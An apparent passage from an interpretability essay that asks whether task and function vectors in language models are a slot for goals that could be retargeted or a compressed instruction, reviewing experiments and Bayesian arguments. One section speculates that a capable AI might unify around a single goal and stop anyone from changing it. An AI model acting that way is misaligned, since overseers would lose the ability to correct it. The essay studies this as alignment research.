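| Give the past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Give the antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Translate into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The composed vector beat ten examples on three tasks and matched or beat the extracted vector on every task except Last-English-French. Its failures have different causes. GPT-J is poor at Last-Antonym even with examples, so it may have little ability for any vector to trigger. For past tenses and plurals, however, GPT-J scores about 90% with examples and only 29% with the composed vector, so it has the ability but the vector usually fails to trigger it. The composed vector's lower score than the extracted one on Last-English-French suggests that the addition lost or corrupted something. The plain French vector, which is for translating single words instead of lists, works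 on 44.7% of the words that GPT-J can already translate.

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may succeed because different mechanisms select a word from the context and transform it. All eight compositions rely on this separation, switching from the first item to the last, so they do not show that vectors for any two tasks can be combined. Written instructions can also be combined freely, as in "take the last country and name its capital", so composition is evidence that the slot's content has parts, but not that the content is a goal.

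### Moving a question from one story to another

The experiments so far mostly used tasks that a model infers from example pairs. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) looked for a similar division in models answering a question about a text. They split each prompt into a context C, such as a short story, and a request R, such as a question about the story's setting. The correct answer is the request applied to the context, R(C).

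Take one prompt with a story set in Valencia and a question about the city, and another with a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character's name. The experimenters patch the state at the last token of the Valencia prompt, taken after a chosen layer, into the Paris prompt. There are three informative outcomes:

- "Bob", or R₂(C₂), means that the patch had no effect.
- "Valencia", or R₁(C₁), means that the patch carried over a finished answer.
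- "Paris", or R₁(C₂), means that the patch carried over the question and the model applied it to the new story.

In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, patches before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 carried over the finished answer. With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the transferred question about the new story as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. A fixed push towards certain words cannot explain this result, since the patch comes from a story whose right answer was "Valencia".

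They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 sets of tasks, including translation, factual recall and reading code. In 106 combinations of model and task, the model could reliably solve the task without patching. In 98 of these, the patched model gave R₁(C₂) at least 70% of the probability it gives a correct answer without the patch. The main exception was a pattern-copying task in the larger models. In the largest model, an 80-layer version of Llama 2, the patch worked best between layers 39 and 43 for every task. This is about as close as the experiments come to finding a fixed location for a slot. However, each patch replaces the whole state at that position, so it may carry other information too.

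Variengien and Winsor also used request patching for a modest form of retargeting. They added distracting text to their prompts, which led models to name the wrong city. One distractor, a Russian sentence about a different city repeated seven times, cut the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model to 15.5%. They then patched in the request from a single human-checked prompt, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. On prompts without an effective distractor, the patch changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. Every prompt asked for the city of a story, so the patch did not install a new aim, but it restored the original question without any retraining.

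In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the attention heads that fetch the answer differ from prompt to prompt. For example, one head helps retrieve the city when it is Cusco but contributes little for other cities. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the division between request and retrieval exists at the level of whole layers but not of single components.

A head that matters only for Cusco resembles the narrow, situation-specific heuristics in Carlsmith's description of a messy system. But many such heads together behave like a general engine, because the request at the last position affects all of them. After a patch, they also behaved much as they do when the prompt contains the transferred question. Content can therefore be exchangeable even when the mechanism that acts on it is messy. A messy mechanism does make it harder to predict which stories the engine can handle, since a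 request may work for one story and fail for another because the model lacks the right heads for it.

### From text to images, and from one model to another

Luo and colleagues tested whether a task vector made from text would work on pictures. In one of the six tasks, the model reads five text pairs that match foods with their colours. The researchers take a task vector from these pairs and insert it while the model processes a picture of a food, with no other indication of the task. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

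| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | not possible | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 18% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 43% | 51% |

The vector worked better than the examples it came from. When the text examples came before a picture in the prompt, the models tended to describe the picture or repeat their input. Luo and colleagues point out that the text must still have produced a task vector at an earlier position, which the model then failed to apply to the image. This supports the idea that later layers take the task from a particular place, since the same information had little effect elsewhere. It also means that the slot, if it is one, depends on other mechanisms to fill it, which failed in these prompts.

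Developers made LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 by training the language models Vicuna and Mistral to handle images. Luo and colleagues next extracted vectors from the original language models, which had never processed a picture, and inserted them into the image models. With these vectors, accuracy on pictures was 37% for LLaVA-v1.5 and 52% for Idefics2, slightly better than with the image models' own vectors. Vectors for the same task also pointed in nearly the same direction before and after the extra training, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 for one pair of models and 0.89 for the other. A similarity of 1 means identical directions, and mismatched vectors averaged 0.58.

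The extra training let the engine process a new kind of input, and the old task vectors still worked on that input. If the model has a goal slot of the kind Carlsmith describes, we would expect the engine to be able to gain abilities this way without changing how the slot holds its content. Shared ancestry probably explains why the vectors transfer between models, but it cannot explain why text and images share task vectors in Mantis-Fuyu, whose base model learned from both together from the start. Luo and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for this sharing.

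### The cost of keeping goals separate

These experiments suggest that networks often represent the current task as something close to a variable that can be swapped out. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope give a reason to doubt that training would lead networks to represent goals this way. They argue that training a whole network for a task is generally better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules, and they support this with a passage from Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023).

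Millidge starts from an idealised planner with three independent parts. A world model predicts the outcome of each action, a reward function ranks the outcomes, and a planner chooses the action with the best outcome. Replacing the reward function doesn't require changing the other two parts. But planning every step from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers often train systems to learn directly which action to take. These systems are much more efficient, but what they have learned for one reward may be useless for another. A fully separable system must also retain information irrelevant to its current goal, in case another goal requires it, and it cannot take shortcuts that work for only one goal.

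Millidge argues that losing flexibility is a good trade if the system is for "one task or a small range of similar tasks", a condition missing from the passage Belrose and Pope quote. Neither essay works out what follows for a model trained on a great many tasks, but the same reasoning suggests that such a model would benefit from keeping its flexibility.

Suppose that separate machinery for one task costs c, and that there are n tasks. Specialising then costs n × c. Shared machinery costs s to build, plus a small amount t for representing each task, for a total of s + n × t. Sharing is cheaper when

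n × (c − t) > s

If c is 10, s is 100 and t is 1, a single task needs 10 units of capacity with its own machinery and 101 with shared machinery. From 12 tasks upwards, sharing needs less. The numbers are invented and ignore the overlap between real tasks, but sharing clearly becomes more efficient as tasks are added. A language model learns from text in which the next passage may be a translation, a list or a legal argument. Most of what it learns is relevant to at least one of these, and it has to keep track of which one it is currently doing. Holding the task as a variable should therefore save capacity.

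The comparison with separately trained modules is a reason for engineers not to build a slot by hand. It does not count against this reply, because networks acquire function vectors through ordinary end-to-end training.

However, the reply only gives a reason to expect the model to represent something as a variable if it varies during training. In pretraining, the task changes from passage to passage, but training always scores the model on how well it predicts the next token. Rohin Shah made a similar point to Wentworth in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, asking why training wouldn't fill a learned search with goal-specific shortcuts if the search only ever serves one goal. The many-tasks argument therefore supports an exchangeable task much better than it supports an exchangeable objective behind all the tasks.

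### Training small models from scratch

If training on many tasks is enough to produce a task variable, one should appear in small models trained only on many tasks. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on made-up problems. In the main problem, each prompt has its own hidden list of weights w, which is the task. The prompt contains pairs of inputs x and outputs w · x, and the model must predict the output for a new x. Training used about 77 million prompts, each with a new w.

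A three-layer model did form task vectors. When Yang and colleagues moved its internal state into a prompt without examples, the average squared error was about 0.25, which was higher than with the examples present but lower than the 1.2 or so for random guessing. The vectors appeared in only one of the prompt layouts they tried. When they put an extra token between each input and its output, as in Hendel and colleagues' arrow format, they found no sign of a task vector. They suspect that large language models use the arrow's meaning as a cue to summarise the task, and that the arrow has no such meaning for a model that has never processed ordinary text.

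Deeper models had less distinct vectors. In eight-layer models, a vector gave results close to random guessing on all three kinds of problem tested, although the models still learned well from examples. Information about the task seems to spread across layers instead of collecting in one state. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model may be able to solve the regression directly from the examples in a single pass, and so has less need for a stored description of the task.

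This counts against the strong form of the many-tasks reply. Training on millions of tasks was not enough to produce a single usable vector, and a model without one could perform the tasks just as well. But these models are tiny, and the tasks within each experiment differ only in a few numbers. A direct test would vary the number and diversity of training tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues mainly varied the model's depth, the number of examples and the problem size.

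They also tried to make the vectors form. Alongside the usual penalty for wrong predictions, they added a second one. At each step of training, they took the state at a chosen layer, inserted it into a prompt with no examples, and penalised the model for any error in its answer:

total loss = error with examples + error with only the inserted vector

The eight-layer models then did almost as well with the vector as with examples, unless the chosen layer was one of the first. Compared with models trained the ordinary way, they were about as accurate with examples and did as well or better on problems unlike those in training. For example, in a task based on shifting numbers according to a rule, they did much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt.

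The second result bears on Millidge's argument because the separation barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, yet ordinary training did not produce it. Together, the two results suggest that how much a slot would hurt performance is a poor predictor of whether one will form. Training may miss a useful separation because nothing in the objective specifically rewards it. Developers who want a task slot can apparently train for one.

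### An engine with its old goals built in

Even an exchangeable slot may not be enough for retargeting. The commenter who raised the example of Stockfish beneath Wentworth's post noted that the program also stores the outcomes of endgames, and that someone who wanted it to collect pawns instead would probably have to recompute them all. He expected that finding good shortcuts for the new goal would require a separate learning process. He also expected shortcuts to multiply a program's speed rather than add a little to it, so that a general search could not compete with a specialised one. On this view, an AI might have a good concept of human values and still be bad at estimating which actions would promote them.

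Wentworth largely accepted this for specialised systems, but replied that most of the risk will come from general systems. Another participant added that a retargeted AI might pursue its new goal inefficiently and still do well enough. The commenter answered that even moderate competition would make the inefficiency matter.

The function vector experiments mostly avoid this problem because they switch between tasks the model can already do. The equivalent would be a Stockfish trained both to win and to collect pawns, with the experimenter only choosing between the two. Composed vectors come closer to a real test, since they specify a combination that the experimenters never demonstrated. Those results are mixed, and the past-tense scores show that a vector can fail even when the model has the necessary ability. The objection therefore doesn't affect the evidence for a task slot, but it weakens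 the inference from that evidence to Wentworth's proposal, which needs an engine that can competently pursue a target it has never pursued before.

Shah also pressed Wentworth on which part of a system decides where to point its search process, if the system points that process at one subproblem after another. Wentworth saw people's flexibility as evidence that such a search process exists. The same person can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and later moderate online debates. He thought that someone able to edit a brain could retarget a human's search too, although the result would be very unlike a normal person, since most people spend little time on deliberate search. The analogy supports the slot reading only for tasks, because people can switch tasks without changing their objectives, as the office worker with a new job does.

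### Aims without a slot

If better experiments showed that no large model has a slot for its goals, that would undermine Wentworth's method and any argument that relies on a clean division between goals and abilities. It would not show that AIs have no aims worth worrying about. The first very capable systems might have many partly conflicting drives, and their eventual behaviour might depend on how they resolve those conflicts as they reflect on themselves. The lack of a slot would then be part of the danger, because developers would have no stable place to put a good goal.

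Such a system might also become more unified as it grew more capable, until it was organised around a single goal that explained most of what it did. By then it might prevent anyone from changing that goal. This is speculative, and humans, who are fairly general reasoners, seem to keep a mixture of aims. But a failed slot test on today's models would not refute this form of realism about goals, because it does not depend on today's models having a slot.

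## The case that the vector is a compressed instruction

The instruction reading explains all the experimental results that favour a goal slot, and does so with fewer assumptions. On this reading, the vector is a brief description of the current task, which later layers use to select something the model can already do. Such a description can be swapped, combined with others and moved between prompts, and none of this requires the model to pursue a goal.

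### A reference to a procedure

Todd and colleagues describe what they found as "a rudimentary form of function references", an idea from programming. A photo editor, for instance, might have separate routines for cropping, sharpening and rotating an image. When the user picks a tool, the program stores the address of its routine in a variable, and the next click runs the routine at that address. The address is tiny compared with the routine, and it is useless in a program that lacks the routine.

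The photo editor comparison explains much of the evidence for a goal slot. Changing the stored address changes what the editor does without changing what it can do. The new address takes effect regardless of what the user chose before, much as a task vector usually overrides conflicting examples in the prompt. The program also stores the address in one place, where later steps look it up. But we wouldn't say the editor has acquired the goal of sharpening images, because it doesn't compare sharp and blurry outcomes or try something else when the routine fails.

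Adding and subtracting function vectors sometimes gives a working vector for a new task, whereas adding the addresses of two routines gives the address of something unrelated. A written instruction is therefore a closer comparison than an address, because its phrases recombine in the same way.

### What the vectors decode to

To find out what the function vectors contain, Todd and colleagues passed them directly through GPT-J's decoder, which normally receives the final state of the residual stream, and listed the most probable tokens.

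| Task | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Name the capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| English to French | mostly fragments, such as "masc" and "embr" |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |

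For four of the tasks, the decoded words are possible answers, while those for the antonym task suggest reversal. Hendel and colleagues also decoded their task vectors, and some of the top words described the task. For French-to-English translation, these included "English" and "translate", which did not appear in the prompt.

Decoding a function vector into words is a weak guide to what it does, even when words like "negate" and "translate" look like pieces of an instruction. The French vector decodes to nonsense and still makes GPT-J translate. The lists of capitals and plurals also suggest a simpler explanation, that a function vector raises the probability of a set of likely answers and the query determines which one is right.

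Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that decode to the same words. They took the decoded distribution for a task, kept only its top k tokens, and searched for a vector that reproduces it:

v̂(k) = the v that minimises the cross-entropy between the top-k distribution and D(v)

Here D is the decoder, and cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution predicts another. The search produced rebuilt vectors that decode to nearly the same probabilities as the targets. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with each vector when the prompt has no examples.

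| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Name the capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

With the top 100 tokens, accuracy falls to about 5% on four of the six tasks. Capitals are the main exception, perhaps because there are only about 200 of them, so 100 tokens can cover many of the answers. A function vector is therefore more than a list of likely answers.

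The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's states contain 4,096 numbers, and the decoder turns each state into about 50,000 probabilities. A vector that matched all of these probabilities exactly would have to point in nearly the same direction as the original, even if the words had nothing to do with how the original works. The good scores for antonyms and French therefore don't show that the vocabulary matters. The score for capitals falls by half when the rebuilt vector matches more words, which suggests that the vocabulary doesn't matter much.

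### One blended example

If the vector is an instruction, it could take the form of an example instead of a sentence. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that an injected task vector works like a single worked example combining those in the original prompt. They start with a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the step that normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to one.

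Let each example be a pair of vectors, an input x and an output y. After training on regression problems, one layer of linear attention answers a query q with

ŷ = Wq, where W = (1/n)(y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ)

Multiplying the matrix yxᵀ by q gives y times the dot product of x and q, so each example contributes its answer in proportion to how closely its input matches the query.

Now replace the n examples with one blend. With weights b₁ to bₙ, its input is x̄ = b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ and its output is ȳ = b₁y₁ + … + bₙyₙ. The layer then uses

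W = ȳx̄ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single line, the direction of ȳ.

Swapping two things shows what the blend loses. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and let the task turn each into the other. With both examples present, W is half of e₂e₁ᵀ + e₁e₂ᵀ. It sends e₁ to ½e₂ and e₂ to ½e₁, which is the right answer at half the length. An equal blend of the two examples has x̄ = (½, ½) and ȳ = (½, ½), so

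W = ȳx̄ᵀ = [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]

The queries e₁ and e₂ both give (¼, ¼). Unequal weights don't help, because the two outputs then differ in length but still point the same way.

Dong and colleagues prove more generally that a rank-one matrix can send x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, so y must be some multiple c of x. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. A single blended example could therefore support copying, where input and output are the same, and perhaps antonyms, if the vectors for "hot" and "cold" are negatives of each other. This is compatible with the earlier proof that no fixed shift can produce antonyms both ways, because flipping a vector's sign is multiplication, not addition.

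To test the prediction on a real model, Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain "a → A", "B → b" and "c → C", so the rule is to switch the case of whatever letter comes next. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The first two columns of numbers are for a vector for one direction only, and the last two are for the mixed task.

| Pair | Forward, vector | Reverse, vector | Mixed, ten examples | Mixed, vector |
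|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

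The clearest evidence comes from switching between upper and lower case. The model does this perfectly with ten examples, but with the vector it produces the right letter in the wrong case almost half the time. Copying and antonyms still work with the vector, as the theory predicts. The French and past-tense rows are weaker evidence, because the model does poorly on those mixed tasks even with the examples in its prompt.

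The blended vector works better than a single real example on some tasks. Dong and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model with either the vector and no examples or one example and no vector. With the vector, the model scored 85.2% on grammatical tasks and 73.5% on translation, compared with 56.2% and 57.8% with the example. The scores were about equal on factual knowledge. Averaging presumably cancels what is peculiar to each pair. The version of their paper published in 2026 accordingly describes the vector as a "representative" demonstration.

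Their theory also gives a reason for the vectors to exist. In the simplified transformer, the blends help when training randomly deletes tokens, because a blend preserves some information about the deleted examples. They don't improve predictions under normal conditions. On this account, the vector is more like a backup copy of the prompt than a goal.

### How far the linear account goes

The rank-one limit is much too strict if taken literally. If every output lies along one line, a blended example can't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, because those answers point in different directions. Yet task vectors handle capitals well. The simplified model has only the information in its examples, whereas a language model learned the capitals in training and needs only an indication that the task is to name them. The linear account must therefore assume that procedures stored elsewhere in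 the network do most of the answering, as the comparison with a function reference would suggest.

The account does better at explaining how the vector forms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the contribution of each example in a prompt. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example and the query, and recorded the function vector that resulted. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the whole prompt from these single-example vectors:

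v ≈ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend on an example's position and stay the same across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the rebuilt vector pointed in almost the same direction as the real one, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. It also recovered most of the real vector's effect when Wang and colleagues added it to prompts without examples.

After the vector forms, the network also transforms it in a partly linear way. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained task vectors directly instead of copying them from a prompt and followed their effect through later layers. Early layers mostly rotate the vector towards directions relevant to the task, and later layers mostly stretch it. This is compatible with the view of Todd and colleagues that the vector triggers nonlinear computation, because a layer can pass the vector on in a nearly linear way and still combine it with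 the query nonlinearly. Tracing how a "translate" vector travels through the network therefore doesn't explain how the model produces the French for "daily".

The failures on mixed tasks therefore have a possible explanation besides the rank-one limit. A real model may have one procedure for making letters upper case and another for making them lower case. A vector blended from both kinds of examples would then support both procedures about equally, and the model would use the wrong one about half the time. Dong and colleagues' results on upper and lower case fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the algebra. Under both explanations, the vector holds a mixture instead of the rule the task requires for choosing between the two conversions.

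### Weighted evidence about the task

A person who receives an ambiguous instruction has to guess what the sender meant, and each further hint makes one guess more likely. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal guesser would do this. If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, the evidence for task A over task B adds up:

log odds after the examples = log odds before + sum over examples of log [P(example | A) / P(example | B)]

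Suppose task A is to capitalise a word and task B is to copy it. The example "tree → Tree" strongly favours A. The example "Paris → Paris" fits both tasks, so its ratio is about 1, the logarithm of that ratio is about 0, and the example adds almost nothing.

The sum over examples has the same form as the one Wang and colleagues found in real vectors. They also found that models give ambiguous examples less weight. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the heads that produce the function vector paid more attention to the clear examples, even when the examples couldn't influence each other. The heads focused on the clear examples still more when examples could draw on earlier ones. The vector behaves like a running estimate of the task, though this doesn't prove that the model calculates probabilities.

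A model's output can be split between several tasks, as an estimate of the task can. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks in random order, 20 of each. In one prompt, the examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, a total of 0.98. The split was less even in other cases. For example, GPT-3.5's output strongly favoured a country's capital over its continent or its capitalised name.

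Models can do this without being trained on prompts that mix tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to return one character from a string of eight, and all the examples in a training prompt used the same position. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth characters, the model gave each answer a probability of about one half.

The task vectors reflect the mixture. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone, at a point that depended on the proportions. Xiong and colleagues also made blends of their own,

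v = λv(A) + (1 − λ)v(B),

and inserted them into prompts without examples. The model again divided its probability between the two answers. However, it gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than it did with mixed examples, and the division followed λ less closely, so blended vectors reproduce the effect without fully explaining it.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tracked the model's estimate of the task as the prompt grew longer. With three known tasks, whose vectors form the corners of a triangle, the model's state moves towards the correct corner as it reads more examples. When the task is of an unfamiliar kind, the state stays mostly outside the space spanned by the known task vectors. Removing that space from the model's states damaged performance on the main training tasks but largely spared performance on the unfamiliar ones,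 which depend on a separate set of directions. The space therefore helps the model recognise tasks it already knows, as it should if the vectors refer to stored procedures. Learning a new task seems to work differently.

These results count against a slot that holds one goal at a time. A slot that holds a blend of goals, as people often do, also fits them poorly. An agent with two goals looks for an action that serves both, like the agent that plans a new route to collect two pieces of cheese. A model with a blended task vector instead gives some probability to both the German word and the Italian one, and either answer serves only one of the tasks. We would expect this behavior from a system that was unsure which instruction applied.

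A better reply for defenders of the slot view is that the mixture may exist only until the model converges on one task. Xiong and colleagues report that this tends to happen once the model has produced its first token. But researchers extract the vector before then, and that vector was supposed to be the slot's content.

### What the compression loses

A compressed instruction should leave something out, as a summary usually does. *The Imposters Among Us*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, describes a case of this. It extracted function vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for moving a month forward by k, with one vector for each k from 0 to 11. With k = 3, for example, the answer to "March" is "June". Some sets of examples used all 12 months, while others repeated a smaller selection.

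When the examples contained only September to December, the vectors made the model do a different task. In 95% of cases it named the month before or after the one in the query, whatever k was. The vectors still passed the usual checks. They were almost identical when extracted from separate halves of the prompts, and adding them raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. That improvement was misleading, because a neighbouring month is the right answer, or close to it, when k is 0, 1 or 11. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength tested with these vectors made the correct month a more common answer than its neighbours.

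Given the same examples in its prompt, the model did the intended task. Its accuracy on the hardest value of k was 54% with the four autumn and winter months and 38% with all 12, and it was equally accurate on months that were not in the examples. If the model took its task only from this vector, it should also have named neighbouring months when it could see the examples. Some of the information about k must therefore have reached the answer by another route, or in a form that averaging a few heads destroys. Vectors copied from the whole state did no better. The post covers one small model and one family of tasks, but it shows that a vector can work as an instruction even if it is not what the model follows when it sees the examples.

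Task vectors fall short in a different way when answers are longer. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested them on 3,096 tasks adapted from a collection of everyday requests, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, and even at the best layer the average score for correctness was below 3. The vectors worked well for translating a sentence into French or assigning "World Cup football results" to sports. But when the task was to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model only repeated the words in different orders, although it labelled them correctly when given real examples. Scores for the form of the answer were consistently higher than those for correctness, so the vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give without enough information to get it right.

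Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks need several vectors, and tested this with car advertisements. The model had to turn each description into a structured record of the car's colour, city and model, in that order. They first inserted one task vector at the arrow before the answer, as usual. They then inserted a separate vector at each step, taken from the matching point in the answer to a worked example. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

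| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect. The step vectors worked, and they did more than copy the example's answer. In one case, a state recorded just before the model wrote "green" made it write "red" for a red car. The state must have carried something like "now give the colour", which the model applied to the new description.

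In Wentworth's terms, each step vector looks like the input to an inner call of a search, and the experimenters found no sign of an outer call. One could still exist, because they looked for a vector for the whole task only at the arrow in layer 15. They also chose the right step vector each time, so they were supplying the order of the steps themselves. For this task at least, they could extract only a series of small instructions.

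### Why switching the task barely changes the odds

A written prompt also switches a model's task. The model translates if a user types "translate into French" and gives opposites if the user types "give the opposite". Nobody concludes from this that the model has a goal slot, so on the instruction reading, the same change of behaviour is no stronger evidence for one when a vector causes it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can even extract function vectors from short written instructions.

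Bayes' rule makes the point precise. In its odds form, it compares how strongly two hypotheses predict a result:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | slot) / P(result | instruction)

Suppose we start by thinking the instruction reading twice as likely as the slot reading, so that the odds for the slot are 0.5. The result is that inserting a vector switches the task. A goal slot would make this very likely, say 0.95, but a compressed instruction would make it almost as likely, say 0.90. These numbers are only illustrative. The new odds are

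0.5 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 0.53

Considering just these two readings, the probability of a slot has risen from 33% to about 35%. The rise is small despite the vector's high success rate because it depends on the ratio between the two readings' predictions, which is close to 1. Repeating the experiment in more models adds little, because both readings also predict that it will usually work again.

One experiment whose result is much more likely under one reading than the other would be more informative than dozens of antonym tests. For example, suppose the model finds another way to the exit in the maze with the blocked corridor. If this result has a probability of 0.7 under the slot reading and 0.1 under the instruction reading, it raises the odds of a slot from 0.5 to 3.5, and the probability from 33% to 78%.

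Defenders of the goal-slot view can reply that the comparison with a prompt leaves out what is new about the vectors. A typed sentence could affect the model through thousands of routes, with no single place where the task is stored. The vector experiments show that one internal variable can account for most of the effect, which no experiment that only changes the prompt could show.

The reply is correct, and a third hypothesis shows how much it achieves. Suppose that the task might instead be spread so widely that no single vector could switch it, and that this diffuse view gives the result a probability of only 0.10. Starting with 20% for the slot, 40% for the instruction and 40% for the diffuse view, the same rule gives:

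| Hypothesis | Before | P(result) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal slot | 20% | 0.95 | 32% |
| Compressed instruction | 40% | 0.90 | 61% |
| No single variable | 40% | 0.10 | 7% |

The probability of the goal-slot view rises by 12 percentage points, so its defenders are right to count the vectors as evidence. But that increase comes entirely from the diffuse view, and the compressed-instruction view gains even more. The odds of the goal-slot view against the compressed-instruction view are still about 0.53, because a compressed instruction is also an internal variable.

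## Whether the vector represents the task apart from its format

If the vector is the content of a goal slot, it should stay the same whatever the format of the prompt. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some extract one vector and add it to prompts in many formats, to see whether it still induces the task (portability). Others extract a vector from each format and compare the results, to see whether the vectors are the same (invariance). A vector can be portable without being invariant, since several different vectors might all work in the same prompt.

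### One vector in many prompts

Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. They then tested the vectors in GPT-J with 20 other layouts, which changed these labels and the marks between the pairs. Adding the vectors raised average accuracy over six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% in prompts without examples, and from 32.3% to 76.2% in prompts with shuffled examples. In the original layout, the same vectors had reached 57.5% and 90.8%, about 15 to 18 percentage points higher. Results in the new layouts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points in the prompts without examples.

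Ordinary sentences, such as the one that called for a synonym, are a harder test because nothing in them resembles a list of pairs. Across the experiment's five sentences, the antonym vector succeeded in 46% to 68% of completions, compared with less than 3% without it. The lowest score came from a long sentence about looking up a word from a book in a dictionary. The scoring was generous, since a completion that defined "fast" as "not slow" would have counted. But GPT-J rarely wrote such definitions without the vector, so the vector clearly changed its completions.

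Todd and colleagues extracted the French vector from pairs of single words and added it to a sentence that asked for a synonym of "link". GPT-J answered with the French word "lien" and then continued in French. The vector seems to carry something broader than "translate this word", perhaps including "write in French".

All of these tests change the prompt that receives the vector but keep the same layout for the prompts that supply it. They show that the vector works across different receiving prompts, at least those where the natural continuation is a word or phrase. They don't show whether supplying prompts in another format would have produced the same vector.

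### Extracting a vector from each format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, directly tested whether the vector represents the task apart from its format. They used seven relations between words, or "concepts": antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats, which were open-ended pairs in English, open-ended pairs in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model might see "spherical" with four lettered options and have to answer "(b)" for "flat". Each combination of concept and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

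They selected heads by causal indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged the effect over all three formats. The format influenced the direction of the resulting vectors far more than the concept did. If the vectors represented only the concept, the antonym vectors from the quiz and from the open-ended pairs would be similar, but in the larger Llama model they were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, although most of those prompts were about different concepts.

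The quiz vectors still contained information about the concept, because they clustered by concept when Opiełka and colleagues compared them only with each other. They still formed a separate group when the model had to write the chosen word instead of its letter, so the split between formats wasn't just a result of answering with letters. Using the wrong heads didn't cause the split either, because even the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format had nearly orthogonal outputs between the quiz and the open-ended prompts.

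### Finding heads that ignore the format

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do represent concepts independently of format. For each head, they recorded its output on every prompt and calculated the similarity between every pair of outputs. They compared these similarities with a table that contains 1 where two prompts share a concept and 0 where they don't:

score(ℓ,j) = ρ(similarities between the head's outputs, same-concept table)

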